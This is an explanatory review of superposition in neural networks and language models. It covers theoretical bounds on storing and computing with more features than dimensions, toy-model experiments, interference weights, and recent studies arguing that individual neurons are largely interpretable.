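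Directions that all lean the same way may therefore be perfectly readable. Luisto measured the similarities between input embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before any processing. In most of the 13 older models measured, the similarities were mostly positive instead of centred on zero, averaging 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT. A component shared by all tokens could account for such averages, and it would not affect readouts at right angles to it.

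Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout doesn't change how the required width grows. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if its output separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, a threshold on the linear reading does too. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for thresholds. The ReLU helped the toy networks because their training minimised the average error, but a guarantee for every input must also cover the rare inputs on which features cancel.

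### Every input or most inputs

In the example, each active feature typically shifts the reading of another feature by about 1/64, up or down at random. These shifts mostly cancel, so the total interference from 50 active features is typically √50/64, or about 0.11 of the signal. The largest overlap among the 500 billion pairs of directions also happens to be about 0.11. A guarantee for every input has to allow for 50 active features that all overlap with the target by this much and with the same sign, in which case the interference could reach 50 × 0.11 = 5.5 times the signal.

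That bound is too pessimistic, because no feature has 50 neighbours so close to it. But if the 50 features that overlap most positively with a given target are all active, together they add about 3.2 to its reading, enough to make the target look strongly active when it is absent. Such inputs exist for every feature, but if the 50 active features are chosen at random, the interference on a given feature exceeds 1 only about once in 10¹⁹ inputs.

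Smaller errors are more common. If a feature counts as active when its reading is above 0.5, about three of the million absent features pass the threshold on a typical input, while the layer misses an active feature on only about one input in 8,000. False alarms are the bigger problem at this threshold because there are 20,000 times as many absent features as active ones. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces false alarms to about one input in 36 but increases misses to about one in 160.

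Vompa turns this reasoning into a theorem. For random directions and any fixed set of k active features, all N readings are accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ 2k log(2N/δ)/ε²

With k = 50, N = one million, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%, this requires about 7,600 dimensions. The corresponding construction that works for every input required 550,000. With 4,096 dimensions, Vompa's theorem covers about 26 active features. The required width now grows in proportion to k instead of k² because random contributions partly cancel, and their total typically grows only as √k. Vompa checked the predictions in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each setting. A Gaussian approximation of the failure rate became accurate as failures became rare.

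Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, find a similar gap for readouts with a bias and a ReLU that have to identify which features are active. Their main result for typical inputs assumes fixed directions and random active features. If the directions are evenly spread and overlap little enough, the readout identifies the active features with high probability for k up to order d/log N. These conditions are demanding, and in the example an overlap of 0.11 is already too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

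Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a test for whether the readout can identify the active features on every input when directions have length 1. It can do so if and only if, for every feature, the k largest positive overlaps plus the sizes of the k − 1 largest negative ones total less than 1. Positive overlaps could make an inactive feature look active, and negative ones could hide an active feature. Random directions pass the test for k up to order √(d/log N), which is about 6 in the example.

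Equiangular tight frames do better. In these arrangements, every pair of directions has an overlap of the same size, equal to the Welch bound. If one existed with a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, it would pass the test up to k = 32, which is still short of 50.

The 40 matrices that Borobia and colleagues examined would do worse than random ones if a linear readout had to work on every input. With enough active features, there is at least one feature for which every linear readout fails on some input. All 40 matrices reached that point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random directions of the same shape.

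Guarantees for most inputs seem closer to what a language model needs, since training rewards good predictions on average. But "most" here refers to random directions or random combinations of features, neither of which describes text. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions, though a model must separate them to understand "Christmas in July". A combination that would be extremely rare under random selection could be common in text, and training could have arranged the directions so that common combinations cause few problems.

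### Finite precision

The counts so far treat activations as exact real numbers. With unlimited precision, even one coordinate could distinguish infinitely many states, because its decimal expansion could encode anything. Shi and colleagues give the limit for a real computer. If each coordinate lies between −R and R and values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable, the number of distinguishable states M satisfies

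log₂ M ≤ d log₂(1 + 2R/δ)

This limit is far away in the example. With 256 distinguishable values per coordinate, 4,096 coordinates can carry 32,768 bits. Specifying which 50 of a million features are active takes about 780 bits, and giving each one's strength to 8 bits adds another 400. Interference therefore becomes a problem long before the layer runs out of distinguishable states. (How much information a model's weights can store is a separate question, relevant to forgetting.)

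A more compact code could list each active feature's number and strength. But as Vompa points out, a small error in such a list could turn one feature into a completely different one. With nearly orthogonal directions, a small error in the activation changes each feature's reading only slightly. Such a list would also be very hard to learn by gradient descent, which relies on small changes having small effects.

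### An estimate for real models

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tries to estimate how many nearly orthogonal directions fit in real models. The feature directions are unknown, so Guha measured the input embeddings instead, which are easy to obtain and lie in the same space. For each model, Guha calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of token embeddings and took the mean plus two standard deviations as ε, the overlap that the model tolerates between unrelated directions. Guha assumes that pairs above this threshold are related, such as "cat" and "cats".

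The models fell into two classes. In the first, ε was above 0.2, so the embeddings were not close to orthogonal. Most of these models were relatively narrow and used the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into predictions. In the second class, ε was below 0.1, and Guha estimated capacity only for these models.

The usual formula for random directions gives absurdly low numbers here. For Llama 2 7B, with d = 4,096 and ε = 0.0645, it allows about 8 directions, or 277 with a constant that Guha adjusted to simulations. The model has 32,000 tokens. Guha therefore used gradient descent to spread up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible in spaces of up to 4,096 dimensions. The results fitted the formula

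N ≈ d exp(dε²/C), with C ≈ 1.29

with an average error of 8%. A version with four adjustable constants reduced the error to 5%, and Guha used it for the estimates. Llama 2 7B came out at about 40 million directions. Most models ranged from about 500,000 for Phi 2 to 120 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, or roughly 10⁵ to 10¹¹. Llama 2 70B was an outlier at nearly 10¹⁶.

These numbers are very uncertain. Guha cautions that the threshold is a rule of thumb and that small changes in it can change the estimate enormously. At d = 8,192, increasing ε from 0.05 to 0.09 raises the estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion. The choice of formula also matters, because the estimates extrapolate far beyond 32,000 vectors. For Llama 2 7B, the simpler formula gives about 2 billion directions, roughly 50 times as many as the version with four constants gives.

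Another problem is that the formula describes the largest overlap among all pairs, while the measured ε describes a fairly typical one, which some pairs exceed. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have an ε of about 0.031 whether there were a thousand of them or a trillion, so this measure alone can't set an upper limit on their number. Llama 2 7B's 32,000 embeddings are also no evidence of unusually efficient packing, because random vectors would have overlapped less by the same measure.

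Guha also found that, within the second class, wider models tended to have a smaller ε, meaning their embeddings were closer to orthogonal. Guha suggests that wider models may give up room for more directions in return for more reliable readings, or may not need more directions, but adds that few of the models were wider than 6,000 dimensions. Geometry alone would produce such a trend, since the overlaps of random directions shrink as 1/√d, where d is the width. In the Llama 3.1 family, ε was 0.055, 0.044 and 0.048 at widths of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, while random directions would have given 0.031, 0.022 and 0.016. The two wider Llama models therefore exceeded the random value by a larger factor than the narrowest one did, which makes it hard to infer a preference for orthogonality from the trend.

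Even a reliable count of available directions would not tell us how many features a model has. Token embeddings are probably mixtures of several features, so their overlaps may differ from those between features. Some of the available directions may correspond to nothing the model has learned. The rest are usable only if few enough are active together for later layers to read them. Garg and colleagues also point out that if the next layer has a few thousand neurons, it has only that many linear readouts, so it can't read exponentially many features individually.

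## How many features can a network compute with, rather than store?

A network carries features from layer to layer and also computes new ones, which requires neurons as well as dimensions. Suppose one feature is 1 when a text is in French, another is 1 when it is about tennis, and a later layer needs the feature "a French text about tennis". This new feature is the logical AND of the first two, so it is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

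No linear readout can produce the AND of two features. A weighted sum that stays at 0 when either feature is active alone must give both features a weight of 0, so it is also 0 when both are active. A single ReLU neuron is enough, because ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) has the right value in all four cases. But N features form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, about 50 million for N = 10,000, and no layer has that many neurons. A layer that computed the AND of every pair would have to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, which is called computation in superposition.

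### Sharing neurons between ANDs

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show how one layer of d neurons can compute the AND of every pair of inputs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it outputs the number of active inputs in its subset minus 1, or zero if fewer than two are active. One reads "French and tennis" by averaging the neurons that connect to both inputs.

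Take 4,096 neurons, each connected to a random 5% of 10,000 inputs, with five inputs active at a time. Any two inputs share about ten neurons. The errors come from other active inputs that connect to the same neurons:

- If French and tennis are both active, each shared neuron outputs 1, plus 1 for every other active input it connects to. The average reading is 1.15.
- If only French is active, a shared neuron should output 0, but one more active input is enough to set it off. The average reading is 0.20.
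- If neither is active, it takes two other active inputs on the same neuron to cause an error. The average reading is 0.02.

Individual readings scatter around these averages because each depends on only about ten neurons. About 1,800 of the 50 million pairs share no neuron, so the layer can't compute their AND. To cover every pair, Hänni and colleagues let the number of shared neurons grow as log⁴N. A width of order log⁸N/ε² is then enough for a fixed k and a permitted error ε. This width grows more slowly than any power of N, although the number of ANDs grows as N². But the theorem is no guide to the size of a real layer, because for a million inputs, as Shi and colleagues point out, log₂⁸N alone is about 25 billion.

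So far each input has had its own coordinate. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, every neuron also picks up interference between them, and the width d must grow faster. Hänni and colleagues give the required width as about N^(2/3) in their abstract and about √N in a theorem, ignoring logarithmic factors. A rough calculation supports the larger figure for random feature directions. A neuron that connects to a fraction 1/√d of the inputs adds up N/√d readings, each with a random error of about 1/√d. The total error is about √N/d^(3/4), which is small only if d exceeds N^(2/3).

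In a deep network, the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, errors included, and the errors can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert a correction layer after every AND layer. It rounds values near 0 down to 0 and values near 1 to 1, and writes the cleaner features back into superposition. This works as long as N is at most of order d^1.5, again ignoring logarithms. By alternating the two kinds of layer, a network of width d can emulate a logical circuit about d^1.5 wide and very deep, on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. (Whether language models correct errors like this is a question for the next section.)

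Rounding needs a clear gap between "on" and "off" readings. A threshold that separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it isn't enough, because readings on both sides may lie arbitrarily close to the threshold. Hänni and colleagues give an example of two features that have such a threshold but no gap, where no single MLP layer can make their AND separable.

### The limit set by parameters

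Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a counting argument to show how few neurons any method could need. Choose N′ pairs of inputs and ask for their ANDs in a particular order. There are N′! possible orders, and each one is a different function. If a single architecture must be able to compute any of them, depending only on its parameters, then every order needs its own parameter setting. With B bits there are at most 2^B settings, so

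B ≥ log₂(N′!) ≈ N′ log₂ N′

If each parameter has a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least on the order of N′ log N′ parameters. A layer that connects d inputs to d neurons has d² weights, so a network with a fixed number of such layers needs a width of at least order √(N′ log N′). Equivalently, a network of width d can compute at most on the order of d²/log d outputs.

For example, one layer with d = 4,096 and 8-bit weights holds about 134 million bits, which is enough to specify an ordering of about 6 million ANDs. The number of parameters limits how many features a layer can compute, so only the number of stored features can grow exponentially with width.

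The bound holds even if the network gets a fixed fraction of the test inputs wrong, provided that fraction is below one half. Adler and Shavit count only orders that differ from each other on more than twice that fraction of inputs, so the intended order can still be identified from a faulty network's outputs. There are enough such orders to give the same growth rate. The proof tests only inputs that activate one of the requested pairs, because on most random inputs with two active features, none of the requested ANDs is 1, and a network that always output 0 would usually be right.

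Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the bound, with order √N′ log N′ neurons in a constant number of layers. In the simplest case, each requested AND gets its own random set of neurons, and the network routes both inputs to that set. Inputs that take part in many ANDs need a different scheme, closer to that of Hänni and colleagues. The network removes all remaining noise, so many such blocks can run in sequence. But the construction assumes at most two inputs are active. Allowing up to k active inputs multiplies the width by a factor of order k2^k log N, and at k = 50, 2^k is about 10¹⁵.

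Hänni and colleagues compute all N²/2 ANDs with far fewer than N neurons. This is consistent with the lower bound because computing "all pairs" is a single fixed task, so nothing has to be specified and the counting argument requires no parameters. A later layer that uses particular ANDs still has to select them, but it does so through its readouts, which don't count towards the width. Shi and colleagues add that the difference between the two results doesn't come from allowing approximate answers, because a threshold at 1/2 turns any reading with an error below 1/2 into an exact answer.

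For the same reason, the bound applies to the range of functions an architecture could learn and doesn't directly limit a particular trained language model, which computes only one. Adler and Shavit suggest extending the bound by training a model on each of many shuffled versions of the same text. If each version led to a sufficiently different function, the number of parameters would have to grow with the length of the text, but they don't prove this.

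### How the definition of success changes the width

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates the number of dimensions needed from the number of neurons needed by giving every AND its own output neuron. The feature directions and the k active features are chosen at random. The neuron for a pair adds the readings of its two features. Without interference the sum is 0, 1 or 2, and a sum above a threshold such as 1.5 indicates that both features are active.

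The necessary width depends on whether the expected number of wrong outputs must be close to zero or all outputs must be right on almost every draw. The table gives the limit for N vastly larger than k. It also gives the widths for a million features with 50 active, calculated from the more general formulas.

| Requirement | Threshold | Limit for very large N | k = 50, N = one million |
|---|---|---|---|
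| Expected number of errors near zero | 1.5 | 16k log N | 14,200 |
| All outputs almost always right | 1.5 | 8k log N | 13,000 |
| Expected number of errors near zero | best | 4k log N | 9,800 |
| All outputs almost always right | best | 2k log N | 9,300 |

The requirements differ because the ANDs share readings. If one inactive feature has a very high reading, its AND can come out wrong with many active partners at once. Errors therefore cluster, and a rare draw with very many errors can account for most of the average. One simulation had 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁶⁴ in total. None of its 4,096 draws contained an error, although the expected number of errors per draw was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

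That simulation has far more features than any model could have. In the example with a million features, the choice of requirement changes the width by only 5 to 10%, and the threshold matters more. Raising the threshold helps because false alarms are again the bigger problem.

By the same formulas, reading all of the million features correctly takes about 3,200 dimensions, roughly a third of the width that the ANDs need. The threshold for a single feature has to separate the weakest active reading from the strongest inactive one, while the threshold for an AND has to separate the sum of the two weakest active readings from the sum of the strongest active and the strongest inactive reading, which leaves less room for interference. These figures assume random inputs. If the layer has to be right for every choice of active features, the width grows as k² log N, as it does for linear readouts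 of stored features.

### Does training find such solutions?

Gradient descent may not need to find a special wiring. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes every AND readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√d. The readout adds the outputs of the neurons where the two inputs have weights of the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. When both inputs are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and produce larger outputs on average, while weights of opposite sign partly cancel. A linear probe may therefore find the AND of two features in a language model even if the model never uses it, which weakens the evidence from probes.

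In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a network that was an early example of computation in superposition. It had to output the absolute value of each of many sparse features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this takes two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons, but in the trained network they did. When one neuron raised an unrelated output, another pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU set it to zero.

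Training networks to compute ANDs has given mixed results. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute all pairwise ANDs with a limited number of neurons and found dense circuits, unlike the sparse wiring of Hänni and colleagues. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) reported that small networks trained on selected ANDs learned to route both inputs of an AND to a shared set of neurons. In *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models*, a network trained on a similar task, recognising valid pairs of first and last names, partly used the mechanism that the researchers had built by hand.

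The most closely studied case began with a misleading result. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. A network that computes 50 of these functions perfectly and outputs 0 for the rest has an average squared error of 0.0833 per active feature. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it computed all 100 functions with 50 neurons.

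Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to a detail of the design. The original network first wrote its inputs along fixed random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried this vector past the neurons to the output. Since the directions overlapped slightly, each output picked up a little of every other input. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task was equivalent to training a plain 50-neuron layer to output

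ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the effect of the overlaps. The second term is linear, and fitting it reduced the loss.

Without that term, the network no longer beat the baseline loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. The term might still have helped training find a shared solution that would then work without it. To test this, the researchers trained a network with the term and then continued training without it, and the loss immediately returned to the baseline. They also found that the gain grew with the size of M up to a point, and that the neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions in which M was strongest. Weights constructed from M alone also beat the baseline, but by less than the trained network did, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues note that the loss curves come from single runs.

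Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then found a version that does seem to work, described in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of the error rather than the square. With squared error, the network still computed half of the functions and ignored the others. With the fourth power, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of a network that computes only half. Every other exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8 also spread the error about equally across the functions.

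The exponent matters because ignoring a feature causes a few large errors, while sharing neurons causes many small ones. One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1 under squared error, and as much as 10,000 of them under the fourth power.

The learned solution resembles the construction of Hänni and colleagues. Each feature strongly activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output weights nearly equal a rescaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the matrix that comes closest to undoing them. To test whether the choice of neurons identifies a feature, the researchers took one feature's activation values and placed them on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the second feature had the strongest output. A simplified network with the same sets of neurons and only three adjustable numbers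 had a loss only 13% higher than the trained network's.

When features share neurons, the network systematically outputs only about 81% of the correct value, because shrinking all outputs also shrinks the interference on inactive features. It also saves only half the neurons, far less than the theoretical constructions would save for large N. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, found similar codes in a small network that had to report which of its inputs were active, so these codes are not limited to one task. But developers train language models mainly on the log-probability of the next token, and the squared and fourth-power results don't show which solution that objective favours.

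## Do real language models store more features than they have dimensions?

Nobody has a full list of any language model's features, so researchers can't count them and compare the number with d. The usual evidence for superposition in language models is that sparse autoencoders extract more interpretable directions than the layer has dimensions. This evidence is indirect because the person training the autoencoder chooses how many latents it has. Researchers also test for effects that superposition should have, such as connections inside the model that only do harm.

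The answer may differ between the residual stream and the MLP neurons. The stream is narrow and carries the output of every layer, while each MLP layer is usually several times wider and handles only its own computation. The evidence that features overlap is stronger for the stream. Several results from late 2026 suggest that features overlap less in the neurons than most researchers had believed.

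Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, so the vectors for its tokens can't all be at right angles in the stream, and some must overlap. But tokens aren't necessarily features. If each token's vector is a combination of properties such as its language, part of speech and topic, a few thousand features, each with its own dimension, could be enough to build all 32,000 vectors.

### Loss and width

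The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of their size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that overlap between features is a major reason. They used a toy autoencoder much like that of Elhage and colleagues, but made some features more frequent than others by setting the probability that feature i is active proportional to 1/i^α. They controlled the amount of overlap by changing how training affected the lengths of the feature directions. When training strongly shrank the directions, the model represented only about d features, and when it pushed their lengths towards 1, the model represented nearly all of them.

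With little overlap, the network represents the d most frequent features and drops the rest. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features, which for α above 1 and N much larger than d is

Σ over i > d of 1/i^α ≈ d^(1 − α)/(α − 1)

The loss therefore falls as 1/d^(α − 1), at a rate that depends entirely on the data. Word frequencies in natural language have an α of about 1, and at that value the sum shrinks only logarithmically as the network gets wider.

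With strong overlap, the loss comes from interference instead. Suppose only feature j is active, at strength 1. The reading of another feature i is wᵢ · wⱼ, which adds about (wᵢ · wⱼ)² to the squared error. Random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√d, so this square averages 1/d. Doubling the width d should therefore halve the loss.

Training gave frequent features longer vectors and made their overlaps nearly equal in size, as in an equiangular tight frame, but the mean squared overlap was still 1/d, as it is for random directions. The loss fell as 1/d over a range of fairly even feature frequencies, and faster, with an exponent of about 2(α − 1), when the frequencies were very uneven.

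Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured the output head, a matrix with one vector per token. Each token's score is the dot product of its vector with the final activation. The mean squared overlap between these vectors was roughly 1/d. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as a power of the width, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

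The overlap measurement adds little evidence, because random vectors would give the same result. The exponent is more informative, since dropping rare features would not produce a value near 1 at the frequencies of ordinary words. But the measured exponent, 0.91, is below the predicted 1 by more than twice the stated margin. The wider models in these families also tend to have more layers and neurons, and the fit can't separate the benefits of those from the benefit of width. The power law could also have other causes; for example, larger models might learn more skills or approximate functions better. Because the researchers measured overlaps only in the output head, using tokens as a proxy for features, the result is weak evidence about features in the middle of a model.

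### Error correction

Hänni and colleagues showed in theory that a deep network that computes with overlapping features has to clean up interference between layers. Such a network should react more to a change along a feature direction than to a change of the same size along a direction that doesn't represent any feature. In 2026 researchers tested this prediction in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

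The researchers rotated activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping their length constant, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had little effect, a pattern known as an activation plateau. At larger angles the later activation began to change substantially, and they recorded the angle at which the change passed a threshold.

A plateau shows only that the model resists small disturbances in general. To find out whether some directions are special, the researchers compared rotations towards a single candidate feature with rotations towards a mixture of two. They rescaled each direction by the model's sensitivity to it and fitted the curve

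|a|^q + |b|^q = 1

to the points where the plateau ended, with a and b as the sizes of the two components. If the model reacts only to the overall size of a disturbance, the curve is a circle and q is 2. If each direction has its own independent threshold, a mixture leaves the plateau only when one component crosses its threshold alone. The curve is then a square, and q is infinite.

The researchers tried three kinds of candidate direction. Contrastive directions are differences between average activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions come from a search for directions with the largest downstream effect. The third kind is the decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder's most active latents. The last column of the table uses q to show how much further an even mixture has to go than it would if the curve were a circle.

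| Directions | q | 95% interval | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | under 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | under 1% |

The contrastive result held in all six models. In a toy model with known features, q was above 2 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the tested direction rotated away from them.

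When the exponent q is 2, the response is a quadratic function of the disturbance and has at most d independent directions of sensitivity, so it can't favour more than d feature directions over their mixtures. This limit doesn't apply when q is above 2.

The experiment confirms something that computation in superposition requires, but it does not show that the model has more than d features. A network that gave every feature its own dimension could produce the same result if its later neurons ignored each feature below some threshold. The test used only 33 contrastive directions, which would fit in a stream of a few thousand dimensions without any overlap. The effect is also small. If the thresholds were fully independent, an even mixture would have to go 41% further. When the researchers searched for new features by maximising q, they found directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

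### Interference weights

Overlap between features also affects the connections between them. The direct connection from feature i in one layer to feature j in a later layer is vⱼ · wᵢ, the dot product of j's readout with i's direction. Researchers call this a virtual weight because the model never stores it as a separate number. N features in each layer give N² virtual weights, but all of them pass through the same d dimensions, so training can't set each one independently. Some end up large even though they do nothing for the model's predictions or make them worse, and these are called interference weights.

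*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) shows interference weights in a toy autoencoder with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The task is to connect each feature to itself, so the network needs only the 100 weights on the diagonal of WᵀW. The other entries are interference weights, which are side effects of the overlap between features. Two networks trained from different random starting points both had clearly positive diagonal weights, but their interference weights were unrelated.

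Researchers could easily remove interference weights if they were always small. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and more complex connections to learn. Useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff separated them. Bricken and colleagues' small language model had shown the same overlap, for instance in the weights that connect a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) to the tokens it predicts. Olah and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them.

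In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson identified individual interference weights in a trained transformer (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). Their model has one layer, 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the layer's output from its input. They then wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and predictions.

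They scored these weights in two ways. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when they remove it, so harmful weights have negative scores. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse, estimated as

½ × the average over the text of Var(a)

Here a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to each token's score, and the variance is calculated using the probability that the model gives each token. A weight that raises all scores equally has no effect on the prediction, and its variance is 0. A weight that raises only the score of a very improbable token has a variance near 0, however large the weight is.

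For example, the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only do harm. It does very little because other parts of the model override it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers ranked these weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" and "E" came first and second, and "utions" dropped out of the top places.

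Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. For comparison, the training loss was about 3.33 nats at the end. The remaining network was still hard to interpret. Nearly half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average, which would mean far more helpful virtual weights than the original model has parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units and that the same computation might need fewer connections if described in other terms.

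The example of "IN" and "utions" is good evidence for overlap in the stream because both ends of the connection are tokens from a known vocabulary, so it doesn't rely on a sparse autoencoder or transcoder. But the model is tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so a longer run might have removed some of the harmful weights. In a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many virtual weights between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had not measured harm to confirm it.

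### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

Much of the early interest in superposition came from polysemantic neurons, which seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues wrote that the best test of their toy models was whether the predictions matched the polysemanticity observed in neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that the two are different, because neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition, as in the earlier example of two perpendicular directions turned by 45 degrees.

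Chance can also produce polysemantic neurons. In 2023 Victor Lecomte and colleagues described this "incidental polysemanticity" in networks with more than enough neurons for all their features. Before training, every feature has weak random connections to many neurons. Some kinds of training, such as those that penalise the total size of the weights, then concentrate each feature on the neuron where its connection happened to be strongest. Two features can have the same strongest neuron by accident, and training may strengthen both connections. If each of 1,000 features settled on one of 10,000 neurons at random, about 50 pairs would share a neuron, even though about 9,000 neurons would be free.

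Such accidents don't save space, and counting them doesn't show how many features the network holds. Both they and superposition would become rarer in wider layers, so researchers can't use a drop in polysemanticity with width to distinguish the two. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition unless researchers also show that the layer is short of neurons.

### The return to single neurons

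Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who inspected recurrent networks by hand in the 2010s found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Later studies of language models found that most neurons were hard to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A 2023 OpenAI project counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

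Nick Cammarata, who started that project, now thinks researchers misread the evidence. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, revisits InceptionV1, the image-recognition network in which researchers first described many polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

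The essay also reconsiders a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 and published as an example of superposition. The network seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. But according to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, and nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

If a shortage of neurons caused networks to combine unrelated concepts, smaller networks should do it more. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons instead, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. This is the essay's most relevant test because it directly varies the supposed cause of superposition. But toy networks also drop features instead of having them share dimensions when the features aren't sparse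 enough, so the result may depend on the kind of features an image classifier needs.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate "poles". He estimated that roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many apparent exceptions came from what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually takes on neighbouring concepts. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic, though each step was reasonable. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

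Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide measurements to accompany the essay in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Like Cammarata, they work at the interpretability company Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass raised the loss by 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later neurons used its output, and grouped the cases by role. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

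AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested whether the descriptions predicted the neurons' activity. Given only a description, a second model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

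These causal and predictive tests are more convincing than descriptions based on a few striking examples. But distinguishing a passage from random text is easier than distinguishing it from a similar passage. Tigges and colleagues grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also define a neuron by its role in the computation, so a neuron can have a single role even if the texts that activate it have little in common. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria for a unit with a single meaning, including responding to a coherent set of inputs and playing a single causal role, and argues that the same unit can meet one and fail another. Some of the disagreement about neurons therefore comes from differing definitions.

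*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations based on MLP neurons can be as sparse as those based on sparse autoencoder latents. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. This removes one practical reason for preferring autoencoders, but a sparse explanation can still contain neurons with several meanings.

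The other group studied what neurons add to the stream. Each MLP neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted these vectors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

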